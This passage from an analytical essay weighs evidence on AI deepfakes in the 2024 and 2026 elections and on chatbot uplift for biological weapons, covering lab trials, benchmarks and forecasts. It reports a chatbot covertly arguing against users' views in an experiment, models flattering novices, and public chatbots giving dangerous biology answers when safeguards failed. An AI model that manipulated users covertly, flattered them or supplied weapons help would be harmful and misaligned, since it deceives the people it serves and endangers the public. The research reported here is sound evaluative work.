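| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organization | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
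| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project logged | About 6% |

The shares cannot be compared with one another because each group chose its own material. Meta, which reported its own figure, has an interest in not being associated with deepfakes. Fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking, and they may mistake a convincing AI image for an ordinary edited one. But even if the checkers recognized only one AI fake in three, Meta's figure would rise to at most 3 per cent and the News Literacy Project's to about 18 per cent, so older kinds of misinformation would still make up the great majority.

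Counts of election deepfakes would miss any fake so convincing that nobody questioned it. This gap is serious for local races that few reporters cover, but less serious for national races, where the victim of a damaging video has every reason to have it examined.

Most of these figures also give an item with 50 views the same weight as one with 5 million. The Indian study comes closest to measuring reach because it started from messages that had already spread widely. AI-generated content was rare among those messages too.

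### New Hampshire and Slovakia

Two cases look most like what people had feared. One was a phone call that voters received before the New Hampshire presidential primary in early 2024, in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. Days later, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such robocalls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). It also fined the man responsible $6 million.

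The call shows that someone was willing to use AI to keep people from voting, and that the technology was good enough to try. It is much weaker evidence that AI made a difference. The call was a fixed recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily, and rules against deceptive robocalls had existed for years. Its effect on turnout is unknown. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, it could work only on people who believed that the president was personally phoning to ask them to stay home. The right test would be to compare turnout among voters who got the call with turnout among similar voters who didn't.

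The Slovak case is harder to dismiss. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio clip that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud spread widely. The candidate then lost to the pro-Russian Robert Fico. The clip had the reach and timing that people had warned about, and the election had the result its maker presumably wanted.

The clip reached many people, but nobody knows how many votes it moved. It appeared two days before the vote, which left almost no time for polls before and after, and the people who heard it may already have been inclined to believe it. Nadal and Jančárik, quoted by Simon and Altay, call it "reductive" to describe the election as the first swung by deepfakes, because public demand for Fico's message was strong. Simon and Altay also point to distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling in Slovakia. These are good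 reasons to think Fico could have won without the clip, but they do not show that it had no effect.

### Whether votes changed

In evidence to the UK Parliament, The Alan Turing Institute reported no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. It gave two reasons: there was little AI material compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

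Simon and Altay make a stronger argument that if AI content had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up somewhere even with poor data, perhaps as results that departed oddly from the polls or as strange turnout patterns. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones. That is about right for national contests. But polls miss by a few points for many ordinary reasons, so nobody could identify the effect of a fake that moved a race by half a point. The lack of evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe, but it barely weakens the claim that a fake might one day tip a close race.

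Simon and Altay cite an expert working group whose participants all admitted at their last meeting that they had expected generative AI to play a bigger part in 2024.

### Explanations for the small effect

Some observers attributed the limited impact of deepfakes to their poor quality. A study of the South African election found a handful of AI videos, most of them so badly made that viewers could easily tell they were fake. Yet poor quality did not stop the Slovak clip from spreading. Simon and Altay doubt that quality matters much, because people judge a video largely by who shares it. They argue that shaky phone footage from the BBC will have more impact than a flawless video from an unknown account.

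Another explanation is that cheap fakes, made with ordinary editing or none at all, work just as well. In 2024 one video used actors to accuse Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, of a hit-and-run. In India someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the deceptive items on WIRED's list would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Hwang made a similar argument about cost in 2018.

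This is strong evidence that AI gave propagandists little uplift in 2024, at least for single items. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, though the expense would add up for someone who wanted ten thousand different videos. The explanation also doesn't settle whether misinformation as a whole did harm. And it will weaken as deepfakes get easier to make. Simon and Altay concede that once a convincing deepfake takes minutes, propagandists may see little reason to settle for crude edits.

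Both pairs of researchers put most weight on limited demand. People look for stories that suit what they already believe, the internet already offers more of these than anyone can read, and extra supply competes for the same readers. Research on misinformation from before the AI boom supports this, finding that false and inflammatory content mostly reaches a narrow fringe who go looking for it. But demand can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because anyone can say that a fake that spread, as in Slovakia, met a demand and that one that failed did not. Testing the theory requires specifying in advance where demand is unmet. Kapoor and Narayanan partly do this by limiting their analysis mainly to polarized, close races in which both sides already reach voters well. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more on subjects where little other information is available.

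New laws are a less convincing explanation for the scarcity of AI fakes. Sixteen American states passed legislation on AI around the 2024 election, and the $6 million fine may have discouraged others from copying the robocall. But the federal ban on cloned voices came after that call, and American laws can't explain why AI fakes were just as scarce in India and Bangladesh. Google and OpenAI also restricted what their chatbots would say about the US election late in the campaign. That may have prevented some wrong answers, but it did nothing about fakes that people made with other tools.

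Public awareness may also have helped. Voters who have heard for a year that videos may be fake could be harder to fool. Nobody has isolated this effect, and doing so would be difficult because the warnings reached nearly everyone, so there is no unwarned country to use as a comparison. If awareness did help, the people who raised the alarm deserve some of the credit, as in other cases of the preparedness paradox.

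### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 provided a second test, with far more AI material. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising, published running totals of advertisements that someone had made or altered with AI:

| 2026 | AI advertisements found | Estimated spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million |
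| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and a later release, and the October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The final total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which credits the journalism institute Poynter. About 90 per cent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

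The ratio is large mainly because the 2024 figure was small. Dividing $187 million by 3,000 gives about $62,000, a negligible sum in a national campaign. Almost nobody bought AI advertising in 2024, so that year was hardly a test of it. The comparison may also overstate the growth somewhat, because the Wesleyan researchers were still describing their AI count as a new line of analysis in May 2026, and people find more of something when they start looking for it.

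The 2026 totals are too low. The Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer and had its own staff watch for AI images (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). All three methods may miss an unlabelled advertisement that uses AI discreetly. No federal rule requires a label, and 69 per cent of the advertisements the project had found by September carried none. By October, over 70 per cent of videos were unlabelled, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Franz and Ridout, two of the project's directors, attribute the missing labels to a patchwork of state laws.

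Spending is a better guide to reach than to amount, because it mostly pays for showing advertisements to people, not for producing them. In 2023 and 2024, sceptics argued that AI makes content cheap to produce but leaves it expensive to distribute. In 2026, the campaigns paid for distribution. Reach was therefore no longer the obstacle, and any remaining failure to sway voters has to be explained by how voters responded.

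Much of the AI-generated election content voters saw was not meant to fool anyone. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes depictions of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and of Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, as a gladiator in a packed arena. Both men lost. The pro-Pratt videos, most of them made outside his campaign, had drawn millions of views. *Time* magazine called such advertisements often effective when Pratt still seemed likely to reach the final round, but he did not reach it (Washington Monthly, 2026).

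The advertisements about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, more closely resembled the deepfakes that the warnings described. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one, viewed millions of times, in which a conservative group showed him in a dress, singing about transgender children to a tune from *The Sound of Music*. It was plainly a parody, at least to viewers who knew the film. In another, an AI version of Talarico appeared to read out tweets. The digital-forensics expert Hany Farid told KEYT that he missed the faint label when he first watched it. He also thought the video could reasonably count as deceptive even if the tweets were real, because seeing a candidate read them affects viewers differently.

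Talarico won, and the NPR report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning to use the technology.

His victory is good evidence that AI fakes do not reliably defeat a candidate, but they may still have affected the vote. Republicans, who had bought most of the AI advertisements, lost heavily at every level. A candidate who lost by six points might have lost by seven without them. Campaigns also spend most of their money on races they think are close, so simply comparing races with and without AI advertisements could overstate or understate their effect. A proper experiment would show an advertisement in some randomly chosen areas, withhold it in others, and compare the votes.

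In May, before the election, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisements appeared to be effective, according to political strategists and experts. But in September, *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) described a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by people. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* also discusses signs of a backlash. All of this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because liking or disliking an advertisement is not the same as voting because of it.

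The 2026 midterms help sort out the explanations for 2024. Poor quality now looks like a weaker explanation, because fakes had become much more convincing and still produced no visible swing. So do legal restrictions, because by 2026 at least 29 states had restricted or banned AI in campaign advertisements, yet campaigns spent thousands of times more on AI advertisements than in 2024. The claim that cheap fakes work just as well as AI ones now needs a qualification, since many campaigns with plenty of money and editors chose AI. They evidently found it quicker or more eye-catching, even if it persuaded no better. Limited demand and the general difficulty of changing votes now look like the strongest explanations, though one election with a strong swing against the technology's main users can't settle the matter.

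### Persuasion in conversation

Almost all of this evidence is about things that people watch, hear or read, rather than conversations with chatbots, which experiments show can be strongly persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than people telling a researcher that they have changed their minds, because donating costs them money.

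Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to secret manipulation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

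The gap suggests that an AI persuades best when people agree to hear its case. A covert persuader has to wait for the topic to come up and can't press too hard without giving itself away. This is reassuring about chatbots with a hidden agenda, though the evidence covers only two months and one policy. Open persuasion is more of a concern, if campaigns can get voters to take part.

A Republican operative said in April that AI agents that phone voters and argue for the party's candidates were on the horizon, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). The uneventful results of 2024 and 2026 are almost no guide to what such calls would do. Older field experiments are a better guide because they included personal contact by human campaigners. They found that, on average, campaigning had no effect on the choice of candidate in general elections. Opinions on a single economic policy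 are probably easier to shift than party loyalty in the last weeks of a campaign. But the human campaigners in those experiments could not talk patiently to millions of people at once, and nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with AI in a real general election.

### Trust and the liar's dividend

Some people warned that deepfakes would make voters distrust genuine footage, even if nobody believed the fakes. Politicians could then dismiss a real but embarrassing recording as AI-made, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Vote counts don't measure this harm, because deepfakes can leave the public less able to agree on what happened without changing who wins.

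The experimental evidence is thin. In a small German study, people who saw a deepfake rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. They also became less confident that they could tell real from false. But each participant saw only one short deepfake, and the researchers did not check whether the doubt lasted. Other research has found limited evidence that a politician can gain by calling a true story fake. Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real but doubt that AI adds much to plain lying, since partisans will accept a denial that suits them whatever the excuse. They also note that investigators can still check a disputed image against witness accounts and photographs of the same event from other angles.

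Evidence from elections is mostly descriptive. At the end of 2024, the Turing Institute's researchers reported that AI content had amplified conspiracy theories and other harmful narratives, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*. They had earlier found that people used it to incite hatred against political figures in Britain and to spread confusion. Such content can harm candidates even if they lose no votes. Sexual deepfakes, which also target politicians, do much of their harm in the same way.

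By September 2026 the worry had become more specific. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes people who assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise, and warns that a patchwork of AI campaign standards could push voters away from shared facts. In a March 2026 Marist poll, 85 per cent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. People who expect to be deceived may well discount true reports too, but the poll did not measure this, and Americans had many other reasons to distrust politicians and the press.

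A sound test would track the same people over several years and ask them to judge a mix of real and fake clips. Growing doubt about only the fakes would be good news, but if people also came to reject more of the real clips, the warning would have been right. Until someone does this on a large scale, both the alarm and the reassurance about trust rest mainly on anecdotes.

### Scores for 2024, 2026 and trust

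| Question | Elections of 2024 | US midterms of 2026 | Trust in genuine material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | Public image, voice, video and text generators | Much better versions of the same | All of them |
| Which user | Campaigns, partisans and foreign states | Mainly campaigns and their allies | Anyone who makes fakes, and politicians who deny real footage |
| What harm, how large | Fakes disrupt or sway national elections (inferred from the stronger forecasts) | AI content spreads misinformation and leaves voters confused or deceived; no size stated | People doubt true information; no size stated |
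| By when | End of 2024 | November 2026 | No date stated |
| Under what safeguards | Some state laws, a ban on cloned voices in robocalls, limits on some chatbots | Laws in at least 29 states, no federal rule | Labels on some content, fact-checking |
| How likely | From "could" to near certainty, without odds | No odds stated | No odds stated |
| Outcome | Not borne out | Borne out in part | Untested |

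The 2024 score applies to the forecasts of national disruption. People had the tools and the motive, and many observers were looking, but they found little. The American agencies' more modest forecast, that AI might amplify existing risks, was more accurate, as the robocall shows. Slovakia is not in the table because it voted in 2023. Even if the clip decided that election, it would be one case in two years of voting around the world.

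The score for 2026 is more favorable because the people who issued warnings about that election predicted less. Misleading AI content reached millions of voters, mostly without a label, and some of it misrepresented a Senate candidate. It is not known whether it deceived many of them, and there is no sign that it changed a result. A reader who counts only changed votes as harm would score 2026 as "not borne out" too. Either score is provisional because researchers have had only a month to study the election.

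## Scoring a harm too rare to count: chatbots and biological weapons

Warnings about biological attacks are harder to check than warnings about elections, which happen on schedule. Biological attacks are so rare that a year with few or none was likely whether or not chatbots had made them easier. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, found only 36 attacks with a biological weapon among the 209,706 in a database covering fifty years of terrorism. That is about 0.017 per cent, which the report misprints as 0.0001. The 36 attacks killed about nine people in all, and at least half of them killed nobody.

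When a harm is too rare to count, evaluators can check a warning about it by scoring each step from capability to harm separately. Researchers have fairly often tested the early steps, such as what a model knows and whether it helps more than the internet does, but they have hardly tested later ones, such as getting materials and evading the police. These scores don't give the probability of an attack, but they show which parts of the warning have evidence behind them.

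### What people claimed in 2023

In June 2023, Soice, Rocha and colleagues described a course exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Students without scientific training tried to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had answered questions about many of the steps. Soice and colleagues concluded that once someone credibly identifies pathogens able to cause a pandemic, language models "will make" them "widely accessible", even to people with little laboratory experience. The claim depends on a future discovery, but it concerns models the students were already using.

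*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet. The students might have found the same things with a search engine, so their results are not evidence of uplift. The exercise also had only three groups of three or four students.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) were more careful in their preliminary report that October. They found that chatbots could produce concerning text, but left its effect on a real operation to later research. RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), the newsletter that announced the work, also left open whether chatbots added to the threat posed by information already online. Many readers inferred that harm would follow, though the report made claims only about what chatbots could do.

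Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether models could supply specialist knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could do so for some steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that, without appropriate guardrails, models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, which could greatly widen the range of people with the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack. Amodei offered to brief senators privately on the details, which is understandable, but outsiders could not check the study.

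Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a spoken version of the same passage without the condition about guardrails. The written version is better to score because it is fuller. It is also a forecast, so it needs a separate score.

The two claims apply to different periods. Amodei's window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. The MIT claim has no date, but a fair test is whether the chatbots of 2023 gave such help while they were still among the best available, until roughly the end of 2024. Studies of those models can settle the MIT claim but not Amodei's.

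### Planning exercises with the models of 2023

Mouton and colleagues ran the comparison that the MIT exercise lacked. They recruited 15 teams of three to play attackers and gave each team seven weeks to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. The main comparison used 12 of the teams. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had a different chatbot. The chatbots were models from the summer of 2023, which the report does not name.

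Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The geometric mean suits the subject because a team that cannot make an agent cannot carry out even a brilliant plan for releasing it.

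Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The 0.22-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached the range that the experts called satisfactory.

With so few teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a chatbot could plausibly have made plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Differences between people mattered more than the chatbots did. Three extra teams all had chatbots. Two of them knew little biology and produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans, while the third was expert in chatbots and produced the best. Judging by the logs, the winners seem to have done well on the biology because they read scientific papers diligently. Fewer judges also scored their plan, and did so without the group discussion that had lowered everyone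 else's scores.

Safeguards make the result harder to interpret. One of the chatbots refused to answer so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The study can't distinguish a chatbot that withholds useful information from one that has little to give. It is therefore fair evidence about the products available to the public in 2023, but poor evidence about what the underlying models could have provided without safeguards.

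RAND's press release went further, stating that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that this may overstate the findings of a study that examined only planning. The press release claimed more than the evidence supported, as the warnings of 2023 had.

OpenAI published a larger study the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned some of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists had a research version that would answer questions the public model refused, which removed the main ambiguity in RAND's design. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the measured gain was larger for the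 experts, while most of the public worry was about amateurs.

Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model in 2024 but, as Peppin and colleagues note, did not fully report its method or whether the result was statistically significant. They reviewed all of these studies in December 2024 and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They also argued that access to information is only an early stage in making a biological weapon, and cited estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for the later stages. Some of the reviewers worked at Cohere and Mistral AI, which sell language models and had an interest in the answer, but many were at universities, and the evidence available in 2024 supported their conclusion.

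Their recommendation to shift attention from general-purpose models to those built or tuned for biology has held up less well. Within months, general-purpose chatbots had overtaken human specialists on a hard virology test.

### The charge of premature regulation

Some critics concluded from the studies of early 2024 that proposed restrictions on AI were misguided. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes an "about-face" by experts who had said that chatbots would make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy. Legislators had cited biological threats when they called for a federal agency to oversee AI developers, and some experts had wanted to ban open-weight language models. ITIF argues that such rules would have stifled innovation without addressing the core biosecurity concerns.

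ITIF is right about the ban, because banning the open-weight models of 2023 would have sacrificed a lot to prevent a danger that, as far as anyone has been able to measure, those models did not pose.

The about-face is less clear, because RAND's October report had not claimed that chatbots helped in practice. Its January report reversed the tone more than the finding. ITIF also lists Amodei's testimony among the early alarms, but his claim was about models from 2025 or 2026, and a study of models from the summer of 2023 could not refute it. The American government's response was also milder than the proposals. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies with the most advanced models to test whether people could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results. President Trump later rescinded it. Testing is a sensible response to a warning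 with thin evidence, and by 2025 the test results had changed.

### The companies change their ratings

The change showed up first on written tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. It tests knowledge of how to fix failed experiments, which virologists had thought came only from years at the bench. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

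In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were approaching the "High" level of biological risk on its own scale. The next month Anthropic published a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with its new Claude Opus 4 model did 2.53 times as well as those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed stricter protection, so it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), safeguards it had reserved for models that might seriously help someone make such weapons.

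The figure of 2.53 is a real change from 2024 but less alarming than it sounds, because a ratio does not measure how good the plans were. A group that improves from 10 points to 25 and a group that improves from 38 to 95 have both raised their scores 2.5 times, but only the second has a nearly complete plan. In March 2025 Anthropic said that even the best plan from an earlier trial contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. The trial behind the 2.53 figure also stopped at the planning stage, as the RAND and OpenAI studies did.

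RAND also published a very different conclusion from its 2024 one. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) wrote that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". They based this on examples of what models could explain. Those examples are evidence of the models' knowledge, but without a control group they don't measure uplift, so they can't support the title's claim of increased risk on their own.

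The 2024 and 2025 ratings were about different models, so these reversals don't prove that anyone was wrong. The companies' language also stayed tentative. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices create severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards because of the model's demonstrated abilities, but said it was not sure how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

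### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on that question comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Earlier laboratory studies had been very small. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) included ten novices and found no statistically significant benefit.

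The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

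The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2 per cent), and so did five without them (6.6 per cent). On single tasks, the group with the models usually did somewhat better:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
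| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The percentages come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. The largest difference, in growing cells, narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. Participants with the models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.

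So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, the models would have raised success from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and at the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

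The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect on beginners in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. It also found that about one novice in fifteen completed all three tasks in eight weeks using only the internet, a figure the debate had lacked. Before the trial, some people thought almost nobody could do this without a teacher, while others thought many could.

### Why written tests show more uplift

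Another trial from February 2026 found a much larger benefit, but for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of written biosecurity problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on most of the tests that had expert scores.

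The trials differ in what participants had to do with the answer. A written test requires only the answer, but in a laboratory someone also has to carry it out by hand, keep the samples free of contamination, and notice when cells look unhealthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, even though chatbots have outscored virologists. This makes sense, since a video can show a technique that is awkward to describe.

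Novices are also poor at getting help from a model and at judging it. Experts write the test questions in technical language that already contains much of the diagnosis. A beginner may not know which details to mention or recognize a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, though an expert would ask to see a photograph of a failed experiment. Their confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while participants without models became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

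The written trial had the same problem. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so involving novices often lowered the score.

Scoring exaggerates the gap further. A written test gives credit for each correct answer, while the laboratory trial's main measure gave credit only for completing everything. A model that helps people get most of the way will therefore look impressive on the test but useless in the trial. Active Site explains the low totals by multiplying the chances of success on each task, but multiplying the three core rates gives about 2 per cent for the group with models and 1 per cent for the other, well below the 5.2 and 6.6 per cent who finished. One reason is that participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus. Another is probably that the same able people passed several tasks. If so, the average novice is the wrong person to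 worry about, because a determined attacker is more likely to resemble the few who finished.

The laboratory trial could underestimate or overestimate the danger of real attacks. It might underestimate the danger because people may learn to use models better, and other developers may build tools that make the models easier to use. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial, considers both reasons important. The trial might overestimate the danger because the researchers provided the laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

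The public laboratory trials so far have recruited only novices. However, most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers, and OpenAI's 2024 study hinted that experts might benefit more. METR's post calls for studies of experts but warns that these will be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

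### What the forecasters got wrong

When there are no attacks to count, experts' forecasts are a useful substitute, provided someone checks them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. That rose to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

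Most of the experts surveyed expected this to happen after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio tested o3, they found that it had already happened by April 2025, months after the survey.

They made the opposite mistake about the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues before anyone knew them. (Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.)

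| Who predicted | Success with models | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but every group expected the models to help much more than they did.

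The two errors suggest that people had treated the written test as a closer stand-in for laboratory work than it is. They thought a model able to pass the test was far off and would make a big difference in the laboratory, but one arrived sooner than they expected and made a small difference there.

The forecasts of an actual epidemic also call for caution. By the time of the second survey, the condition that was supposed to raise the annual risk to 1.5 per cent had been met for months. Yet the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even with a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. The two surveys questioned different groups, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, people seem to expect a milestone to alarm them more than it does when it comes. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and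 nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

Nobody has been able to check these percentages against events, and nobody will soon, because even at 1.5 per cent a year most decades would pass without such an epidemic. They are best read as a record of what informed people believed. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if the models were also better protected against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Screening would be useful even if every warning about chatbots were mistaken. As of February 2026, American law did not require it.

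### Later evidence from 2026

Hong and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025, which are now far from the best. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. It recommends running such trials about twice a year, because companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

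AI models have continued to improve on written and computer-based tests. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out biology tasks that also require software skills, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In a further experiment, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. This matters more than another high score because, if such robots became cheap and reliable, a lack of hands-on skill would limit novices less. According to Transformer, most such work still has too many complicated steps to automate fully.

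Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with biologists with doctorates. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Transformer describes a similar pattern in tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The models sped up experts' research but tended to confuse novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgment.

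Some experts who test chatbots for the companies were much more alarmed. They described detailed and dangerous answers from several public chatbots in a *New York Times* investigation from April 2026, which the San Francisco news site SFist summarized. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask, with a "deviousness and cunning" he found chilling. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

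Relman's account is good evidence that safeguards sometimes fail. It is weaker evidence of uplift because, like the MIT exercise, it had no comparison group using only the internet. But the companies also claim more than they know when they say flatly that the answers are harmless, since they concede in their own ratings that they cannot rule out serious help to novices.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and the benefit on digital tasks as larger. The disagreement is therefore narrower in 2026 than it was in 2023. Few people now dispute that models contain a great deal of dangerous biological knowledge, but there is disagreement about how much of it an attacker could use.

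### The record of attacks

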